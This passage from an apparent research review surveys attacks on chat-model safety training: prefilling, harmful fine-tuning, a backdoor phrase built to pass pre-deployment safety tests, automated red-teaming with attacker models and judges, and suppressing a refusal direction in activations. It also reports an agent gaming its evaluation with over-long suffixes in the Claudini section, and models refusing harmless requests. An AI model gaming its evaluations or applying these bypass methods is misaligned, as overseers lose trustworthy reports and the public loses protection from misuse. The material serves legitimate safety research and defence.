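These smaller figures call for some caution because the 2023 tables give one number per condition and no range. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 tuned versions of two models, partly to measure how much the scores vary when only the random seed changes. It confirms the drop in safety but also finds that tuning makes safety scores less consistent. That inconsistency could explain a difference between 12% and 16%, but not a jump from 2% to 89%.

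Open weights mattered less to Qi and colleagues' paper than its place in the literature might suggest. The GPT-3.5 results required only an OpenAI account and a few cents, so the team could have obtained them even if Meta had never released Llama 2. On OpenAI's service, the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. With Llama 2, they could also vary the training procedure, count the updates and add images, and their results showed that the weakness was not limited to OpenAI's models. The explanation of why so little training does so much damage came a year later and did depend on open weights.

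### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they were built from. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no safety fine-tuning. Meta had published both versions of Llama 2 7B, and Google both versions of Gemma 7B, so any difference within a pair had to come from the later training.

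The comparison used the 330 test instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At every position in the answer, both models received the request and the answer so far, and the researchers recorded the probabilities that each gave to the next token. If $p_k$ stands for the chat model's probabilities at position $k$ and $q_k$ for the base model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

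$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, q_k) = \sum_v p_k(v)\,\log\frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose, to simplify, that an answer can begin in only two ways. The chat model refuses with probability 0.96, and the base model with probability 0.3. The divergence is then about 1.0. If both models give the same probabilities a few words later, it has fallen to zero by that point.

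In the real curves for both pairs, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

This measurement requires both the base model and the chat model, with full probabilities from each, so a customer of a chat service couldn't have made it.

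Llama 2 Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases, "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases by inserting them at the start of the base models' answers. Without an inserted opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to begin with an apology and "but I cannot", the rate was 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern from its training data. Training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it to produce a few opening words.

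The usual methods of safety training don't teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. When people write example answers for a model to imitate, they don't write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon refuses from the first word, so it almost never starts a harmful answer that it could be penalised for continuing.

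### Why several attacks work

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ with tokens $h_1, \dots, h_n$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, \dots, h_n \mid x, h_1)$$

Training that pushes the first factor close to zero makes the whole answer improbable, even if the second stays close to one. An attacker then only has to get past the first factor.

The most direct way is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against Llama 2 Chat was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Shallow alignment also explains why GCG succeeds so often even though its objective scores only the opening of the answer. A third attack is to request many answers, varying how randomly the software picks tokens, until one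 starts with something other than a refusal.

In a fine-tuning attack, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples. The error was highest on the first few tokens of each answer because safety training had made those tokens improbable. The gradients were also largest there, so the first updates mostly changed the opening words. The attack success rate was 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

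Shallow alignment is only a partial explanation. Even after 40 harmful tokens, Llama 2 Chat continued safely about 43% of the time, so its training had some effect beyond the start of a response. The measurements also come from only two small models. Qi and colleagues chose them because they believed the models' safety training was the closest available to that of leading closed models, but nobody outside the companies that made the closed models could check.

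### Two remedies and their scores

If ordinary training data has no examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer, one remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues built 256, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They omitted the partial answer half the time and otherwise gave it a random length of up to 100 tokens. The text is incoherent, which is presumably why neither people nor models would write it unprompted. They then trained Llama 2 Chat further on these examples. To preserve the model's abilities, they mixed in ordinary instructions with its own earlier answers to them.

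| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the 330 policy-based requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling, the 330 policy-based requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, a second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison, graders preferred the retrained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

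The prefilling scores are the most impressive in the table but the least surprising, because the training examples closely resembled the attack. GCG is a fairer test, and it still succeeded on nearly one request in five after retraining. An adaptive attacker might do better by aiming the search past the response's opening words. The retrained model also held up better after later fine-tuning on harmless data, though deliberately harmful data could still undo its refusals.

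The second remedy protects the opening words while somebody else is training the model. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the examples. Qi and colleagues' version multiplies the push at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The weight shrinks as the tuned model's probability for a token rises above the original model's. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how fast it shrinks, and the researchers made it much larger for the first five tokens than for later ones. If training has made a token ten times as probable, the weight at the second to fifth positions, where $\beta_t$ was 2, has dropped to about 0.02 and learning has almost stopped. At later positions,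 where $\beta_t$ was 0.1, the weight is still about 0.89.

Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9% without the constraint, but only to 4.6% with it. Identity-shifting data produced a rate of 79.5% without the constraint and 8.1% with it, and the results for Gemma were similar. The constrained models still learned most of what honest customers would want, and their scores for summarising conversations and writing database queries barely changed. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where the constraint reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

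This second remedy helps only a defender who runs the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights will use the ordinary training method, so researchers who want open models to resist tuning have to build the resistance into the weights before release. On a commercial service, the company chooses the method, and Qi and colleagues proposed theirs for services such as OpenAI's. The research depended on open weights, but only closed developers can enforce the defence it produced. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them have adopted it.

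### Prefilling in 2026

Prefilling requires no training and hardly any computation. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls all the text it continues from, including the start of its own answer. Two years after the 2024 paper described the weakness and a partial remedy, the newest open-weight models were still vulnerable.

The widest test comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening, each in five versions, on 50 models from six providers. The main benchmark has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated the answer as harmful, one of them on a scale of how much real help it gave.

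Every model was vulnerable. Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four of them, 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. If the attacker could try all 115 openings on each request, the success rate approached 100% for nearly all the models and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

Any attack will seem more effective with this many attempts, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request to the models 115 times without a prefilled opening. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefilling added fairly little for this model. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without the opening, so its effect on them is clear. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

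Newer models showed some progress. Opening the response with a generic phrase of agreement, as early jailbreaks did, succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, complied with 25% of requests when the attacker supplied the start of that reasoning, but with at least 99% under another variant of the attack. Safety training in these models seems to extend beyond the first few words of a response, but not far enough to stop a better-chosen opening.

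In some of the successful attacks, several reasoning models wrote out harmful instructions while thinking and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues reasonably counted these as failures of the model, since a person running the model can read its reasoning. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most of the requests called for general information rather than difficult technical work. Prefilling also made some models less capable. Most prefilled openings lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 percentage points, although one tailored to that model lowered it by only 4.8.

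Two later FAR.AI tests looked at single models soon after release. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, made directly, and complied with 99.6% of them under prefilling. It kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. They ran the attack through DeepSeek's official API, which accepts prefilled answers, so the attacker didn't even need to download the model. (Prefilling was not its only weakness, since a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked every time.)

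The second model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, presents on the Kimi website as its most capable open-weight model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they started its answers with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

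Researchers have continued to look for safety training whose effect lasts further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. Total suppression over the first 128 positions was about three times that of the standard method on all three models tested. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models also resisted prefilling better.

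*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations still register harmful content deep into a harmful answer. This signal is hard to find at the answer's own tokens, but it becomes very clear if the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. It also gets stronger as the answer gets longer. These models therefore detect harm well beyond the opening words, but their training has failed to connect that detection to a refusal. Anyone running a downloaded model could leave out a check based on this signal, whereas the effects of staged training are at least built into the weights.

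### Safeguards on commercial fine-tuning services

OpenAI was already screening customers' training data when Qi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, but their paper showed how little the screening caught. They uploaded 100 openly harmful examples and, as far as they could tell, triggered no safeguard. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy, flagged all 100 examples, so a much better screen was technically possible. Screening could not have stopped fine-tuning on Alpaca from weakening safety, though, because that dataset contains nothing harmful to flag.

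They tried two further defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first was to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. Adding 100 such examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the identity-shifting data, ten refusals cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, even 1,000 refusals cut it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. None of these mixtures restored the original model's safety.

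The second defence was to test the tuned model before anyone could use it. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker might defeat this with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Their backdoored model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test instructions, a rate low enough that it might well have passed such a test. When they added the phrase to the same instructions, the rate rose to 63.3%.

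Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publication and noted that the company might add protections as a result. Commercial services now combine screening of training data with testing of the trained model. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure cloud service automatically checks training data during import and rejects files that fail. After training, and before the customer can deploy the model, a second system holds simulated conversations with it and looks for harmful answers. Qi and colleagues discussed these kinds of check, though developers were already testing models for safety before release.

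Customers' complaints show that OpenAI applies similar checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed the company's safety tests even though an earlier version trained on the same data had passed. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, from October 2025, customers say OpenAI rejected training files as unsafe even though they contained nothing forbidden. These accounts come only from customers and concern particular cases, but they suggest that the checks cause problems for legitimate users, who can't easily plan around a test that gives different results on the same data.

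Later research has found that such safeguards can still fail. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports successful fine-tuning attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that harmful training data can look entirely innocent.

Fine-tuning is nonetheless still available commercially. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains how to upload examples and train a custom model, though only from models that OpenAI has opened to tuning.

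Qi and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 Anthropic let Claude's API customers write the start of an answer to steer its format. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic has since dropped the option, beginning with the Claude 4.6 models in early 2026.

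## Open models as attackers, judges and shared targets in automated red-teaming

Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and testers try only what occurs to them. In automated red-teaming, an attacker proposes prompts, a target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The attacker is a gradient search in GCG, but it can also be a language model, an approach researchers were already using in 2022. In versions from late 2023, the attacker also uses the target's answers to revise its prompts.

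Open models can serve as attackers, judges and shared targets. A company that hosts a closed model can train it not to write jailbreaks and can ban customers who ask for them, but it can't stop anyone from using an open attacker they have downloaded. An open judge stays the same from one study to the next, and anyone can check it for mistakes. Teams that test attacks on the same open target can compare results knowing that the developer didn't patch the model between tests.

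### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model tries to find a prompt that makes a target model comply with a forbidden objective. A judge scored the target's answer to each prompt. If the attempt failed, the attacker received its own prompt, the answer and the score, assessed what to improve and tried again. The target saw only the latest prompt. The attacker had at most 90 attempts per objective.

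In the main experiments, the attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the judge was Meta's open model Llama Guard. These are the results on 100 requests, from the paper's revised 2024 version:

| Target | Weights | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | Open | 88% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Open | 4% | 56.0 |
| Gemini Pro | Closed | 73% | 23.5 |
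| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 48% | 23.7 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | Closed | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | Closed | 0% | none succeeded |

GCG used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna and 2% against Llama 2. A successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents, while GCG ran for nearly two hours on a data-centre chip. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%, because PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose. Prompts that PAIR built on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes, although GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5.

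Chao and colleagues also compared attackers, using Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although GPT-3.5 was by their account the largest of the three. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker and that it was easier to make the open models write in the format the software required, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

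PAIR doesn't need access to model weights, however. Chao and colleagues ran their experiments through public APIs, and GPT-3.5 also worked as an attacker, though less well. Mixtral's release gave them a capable attacker that had little safety training and that no single company could withdraw.

### HarmBench and a shared set of targets

By early 2024 researchers had published many attacks but had no common way to rank them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Even changing the permitted length of the target's answer could move the success rate by up to 30% when the judge worked by matching phrases.

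HarmBench fixes the length of the target's answers and supplies 510 harmful requests, or behaviours, 110 of which include an image. Another 100 come with a passage of text that the answer has to use, which makes them hard to satisfy with a search engine. In a short test with Google, one of the researchers found answers to half of a sample of 20 AdvBench requests but to none of a sample of 20 of these. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to judge the answers to most requests. They wanted an open judge because a closed one can change or disappear. An attack counts as successful if the answer is a clear attempt at what the request asks for, even if, for example, it contains code with errors.

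HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. A developer who tests a model against a single attack can therefore easily overestimate its safety. Within model families, robustness did not correlate with size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while differences between families were large. This suggests that the training method matters more than scale, at least in that range, and FAR.AI's later tests of prefilling suggest the same.

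Mazeika and colleagues also used the weights to build a defence. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, used GCG to improve them against the model during training, and taught the model to refuse each new version. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2's robustness improved less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR.

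The R2D2 defence failed against an adaptive attack within months. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) fitted their prompt to each model and jailbroke R2D2 on all 50 of their requests. The best earlier result they cite is 61%, on a different set of requests. HarmBench's original 18 attacks could not have revealed this weakness because none was designed specifically for R2D2.

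### How the judge changes the result

Suppose an attack produces 100 answers. Eighty contain no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", but only 45 of those are harmful. The other 35 ramble, change the subject or offer harmless generalities. A judge that checks for refusal phrases gives a success rate of 80%, while a careful human reader gives 45%.

A judge can make two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $\alpha$ the share of harmless answers that the judge calls harmful (its false positive rate), and $\beta$ the share of harmful answers that it misses (its false negative rate). The reported rate is then

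$$\hat{a} = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha$$

In the example, the judge misses nothing but wrongly counts 35 of 55 harmless answers, so $\alpha$ is about 64%.

This is close to what real tests have found. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts and answers, then added 100 harmless examples and compared six judges with the experts' majority vote. The last column below uses the formula to calculate the success rate each judge would report for an attack whose true rate is 45%.

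| Judge | Weights | False positives | False negatives | Reported rate if the truth is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | no model | 64.2% | 9.1% | 76% |
| HarmBench classifier | Open | 26.8% | 12.7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 11.6% | 5.5% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Open | 13.2% | 10.9% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46% |
| Llama Guard | Open | 9.0% | 60.9% | 23% |

The figure for the HarmBench classifier probably understates its performance, since many of its false positives came from the 100 added examples, which resemble harmful exchanges but are benign.

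Llama Guard misses so much partly because Meta built it for a different job, as a filter that companies could put around a chatbot. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model on prompts and answers that Meta's red team had sorted into categories such as violence and criminal planning. The prompts came from an Anthropic dataset. The filter can assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, and operators can write their own list of prohibited categories into its instructions. The moderation services in the paper's comparison applied a fixed policy and were available only through an API. Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard's weights so that users could adapt the filter without depending on a paid service.

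PAIR uses Llama Guard as its judge because the model has few false positives and anyone can rerun it. But when an attack keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, even rare false positives add up. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. The actual effect is smaller because real errors are not independent, since a plain refusal is easy to recognise every time. It is still better to score the final answers with a judge that the attack has not used. JailbreakBench therefore bars entrants from using its judge while they develop attacks or defences.

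JailbreakBench also retested PAIR with the same attacker, 100 requests and target versions, but with Llama 3 70B as the final judge. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 69% on Vicuna and from 48% to 34% on GPT-4, but rose from 51% to 71% on GPT-3.5. Chance may account for some of these differences because the attacker's prompts vary between runs.

Chao and colleagues selected Llama 3 70B as the judge for JailbreakBench because it agreed with the experts about as often as GPT-4 did (90.7% compared with 90.3%) and would not change. Without special instructions, it often refused to judge the material, and the 8-billion-parameter version often refused even with them. Open models may therefore also refuse to act as judges, although researchers can choose among many of them.

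JailbreakBench publishes the attack prompts and the targets' answers so others can rescore them with a better judge. It also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%, although some of those requests were borderline. Llama 2's strong results against PAIR and GCG therefore came with many unnecessary refusals.

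Newer open judges can do better than some closed ones. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreak conversations, tested judges on data labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had an F1 score of 86%, compared with 66% for the closed GPT-4o mini and 62% for Qwen3 8B. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the judge flags.) The estimated error rates for gpt-oss-20b were 12% false positives and 15% false negatives. If 45% of attacks truly succeeded, these errors would nearly cancel out and the measured rate would also be 45%. If only 10% succeeded, the measured rate would be 19%. Judge error is therefore a particular problem in tests of well-defended models, where few attacks succeed.

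Researchers can't simply correct for published error rates either, because the rates depend on the text being judged. Phrase matching agreed with experts on 80% of examples in PAIR's test and on 56% in JailbreakBench's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that a judge's accuracy changes with both the attack and the target model. Judges also differ in consistency. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that success rates were stable over three runs with the HarmBench classifier but varied more with a GPT-4 judge. An open judge makes a result repeatable, but the result can still contain the same errors on every run.

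### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR sends isolated prompts and needs software to manage the search. Reasoning models, which write out a plan before they answer, can run a whole attack as a conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four such models written instructions, a harmful objective and ten turns to persuade a target. The target could see the conversation so far, and the researchers did not intervene.

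They tested 70 objectives on nine targets. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. An attacker's percentage below is the share of objectives on which it got an answer with the top score from at least one target. A target's percentage is the share on which it gave such an answer to at least one attacker.

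| Role | Model | Weights | Share of 70 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 90% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 87% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 71% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | Open | 13% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 90% |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | Open | 71% |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 71% |
| Target | GPT-4o | Closed | 61% |
| Target | o4-mini | Closed | 34% |
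| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 33% |
| Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 3% |

(Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick were the other two targets.)

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 objectives produced a top score in at least one answer. Each objective had 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten answers per pairing, so it had 360 chances to succeed. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a single attempt works.

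Two control experiments suggest that the attacks succeeded because of the attackers' planning. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the targets, the average harm score stayed below 0.6 for every model. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker, only four of 900 answers received the top score. They also compared the judges' scores with their own ratings of 100 answers and found close agreement on average, though the judges agreed only moderately with one another on the exact score.

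The best and worst attackers were both open models, so openness doesn't explain which ones did well. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or dropped its role and began steering the conversation towards safety. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it had succeeded. Two closed models, from Google and xAI, also attacked effectively despite whatever restrictions their developers had in place. Google and xAI can still tighten those restrictions, which DeepSeek can't do for downloaded copies of R1.

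Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They added a fixed instruction to every message, telling the target to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had sought harm or escalated towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages then got a top score. They did not test how much the instruction would interfere with ordinary conversations.

### Agents that design the attacks

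In 2026, researchers began to use AI agents to design the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and scores of more than 30 published GCG-style attacks. It then repeatedly proposed a new search algorithm, programmed it, ran it on a computing cluster and studied the result, with a fixed limit on computation for each attempt.

One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model for classifying content as safe or unsafe. The attacks tried to make it label dangerous requests as safe. Claude developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of these, while Claude's best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. Claude's figures are probably somewhat too high, because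 the researchers chose the best of about 100 versions in each run by its score on those same 40 requests.

A second experiment is more convincing because its final test differed more from the development work. Claude developed algorithms that made three small open models, from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Gemma families, output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then ran them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is only supposed to process. The best algorithm succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

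The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. With only GCG's code to start from, Claude did far worse, even though it could search the internet. Late in one run it began to game the evaluation, for example by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed. This improved its score on the development request but not on the held-out ones. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude in the random-token experiment and better on a smaller version of the Meta model. A closed developer that stopped its agents from doing such work would therefore not prevent others from doing it.

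The algorithms from *Claudini* need the target's gradients, so the search method transferred to the Meta model, not a finished attack string. The code is public, but for GPT-5 and Claude, only the companies that hold the weights can use these algorithms directly.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a related project, does reach closed models. It used GPT-5 to design complete red-teaming systems, including the instructions, the scoring and how one attempt leads to the next. In these systems, Mixtral or Qwen3 8B was the attacker, small open models were the targets, and the HarmBench classifier was the judge. GPT-5 wrote several designs per generation, and the software kept the one with the highest success rate. The final designs had success rates of 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B.

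Without further redesign, the systems succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 60% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper reports 48% in its table and 44% in its text. X-Teaming, an earlier system designed by people, had reached 95.5%, 75.5%, 67.9% and 47.5% on the same four models. The automatic designs were therefore modestly better on OpenAI's models and no better overall on Anthropic's. Yuan and colleagues took the X-Teaming figures from another paper.

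Open models made the development stage practical because it required many harmful requests and a fixed judge. But the designer, GPT-5, was a closed model, and when Yuan and colleagues replaced it with the open model DeepSeek-R1, the search produced weaker systems.

These results also depend heavily on how answers are scored. On StrongREJECT, a stricter test that grades the quality of harmful answers from 0 to 1, the systems averaged 0.58 on Llama 2, 0.59 on Llama 3 and 0.85 on Qwen3. The Llama averages suggest that many of the nominal successes on those models were not very useful to an attacker, although an average grade is not a success rate. Yuan and colleagues had five people check 200 answers and found that 91% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged as harmful were in fact harmful. The classifier also flagged a quarter of the answers that people considered harmless.

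### Use by closed developers and the ageing of public tests

At least one developer of closed models has used these public resources in its own reporting. According to Chao and colleagues, the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 used JailbreakBench material within two months of its preliminary release. They mention this when discussing the benchmark's list of behaviours, which is a set of requests, not an open model. This shows that academic red-teaming influenced how Google measured safety, but not that Google changed Gemini as a result.

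Public tests also lose value as developers and attackers adapt to them. A popular handwritten jailbreak in JailbreakBench worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none of those to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had patched it. In 2026, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on only 8% of 50 HarmBench requests to gpt-oss-120b, while their own search succeeded on 90%. A test that relied on the handwritten prompts would have made the model look very safe.

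The requests also become less useful over time, and some were poor to begin with. Meade and colleagues had noticed near-duplicates in AdvBench, and Hagendorff and colleagues also found requests that a text model make videos and statements that asked for nothing. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new objectives and share them only with people who ask, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for others to repeat the study. HarmBench publishes all its behaviours but forbids researchers from tuning attacks or defences on 410 of them. That rule relies on trust, and it can't keep the requests out of a later model's training data.

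Old targets raise a similar problem, because a higher score on an old model is weak evidence about current ones. Both *Claudini* and *AgenticRed* still used Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, as a target, which lets researchers compare new attacks with old ones. *Claudini* proposes a more demanding standard, that nobody should trust a new defence until it has survived an automated search designed to break it. Only the developer of a closed model, or someone it gives access to, could run such a search on that model.

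## The discovery of a refusal direction inside open chat models

GCG, PAIR and fine-tuning attacks can defeat a model's refusals without showing what inside the model produces them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced the refusals of 13 open-weight chat models to a single direction in each model's activations in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

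*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted on a forum in April 2024, describes how the project began as an attempt to identify the individual parts of the network that produce a refusal. That attempt gave the researchers a rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so they turned to patterns in the activations as a whole. Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised the project in a training programme for AI safety researchers.

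### Measuring a direction

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in activation space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. A direction in this space is like north-east on the map. Many concepts seem to have their own direction, so that the more strongly a text involves the concept, the further its activations lie along that direction.

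To find a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The subtraction largely cancels out whatever the two groups have in common, such as being written as instructions.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0). If a new request produces the activation (3, 4), its component along that direction is

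$$(3, 4)\cdot(1, 0) = 3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 = 3$$

The second number does not affect this measurement and could represent something else, such as the topic. A monitor that raises an alarm above 2 would flag the request before the model wrote anything. A lower threshold would catch more harmful requests but also raise more false alarms.

However, a difference between averages is only a correlation. It might reflect the different vocabulary of harmful requests and have no effect on the model's answers. Testing whether the signal causes refusals requires changing it and checking whether the refusals change too.

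### The two causal tests

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the first test, Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction while the models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The 1% and 15% figures differ partly because an answer without a refusal phrase can still be harmless.

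In the second test, the researchers added the signal while the models answered 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse. The preview gives examples from Gemma 7B, which declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that would be "unethical and potentially harmful". It also called gamification inappropriate for education when asked why gamification was important there.

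Removing the signal tests whether the model can refuse without it, while adding the signal tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal even when the request gives no reason for one.

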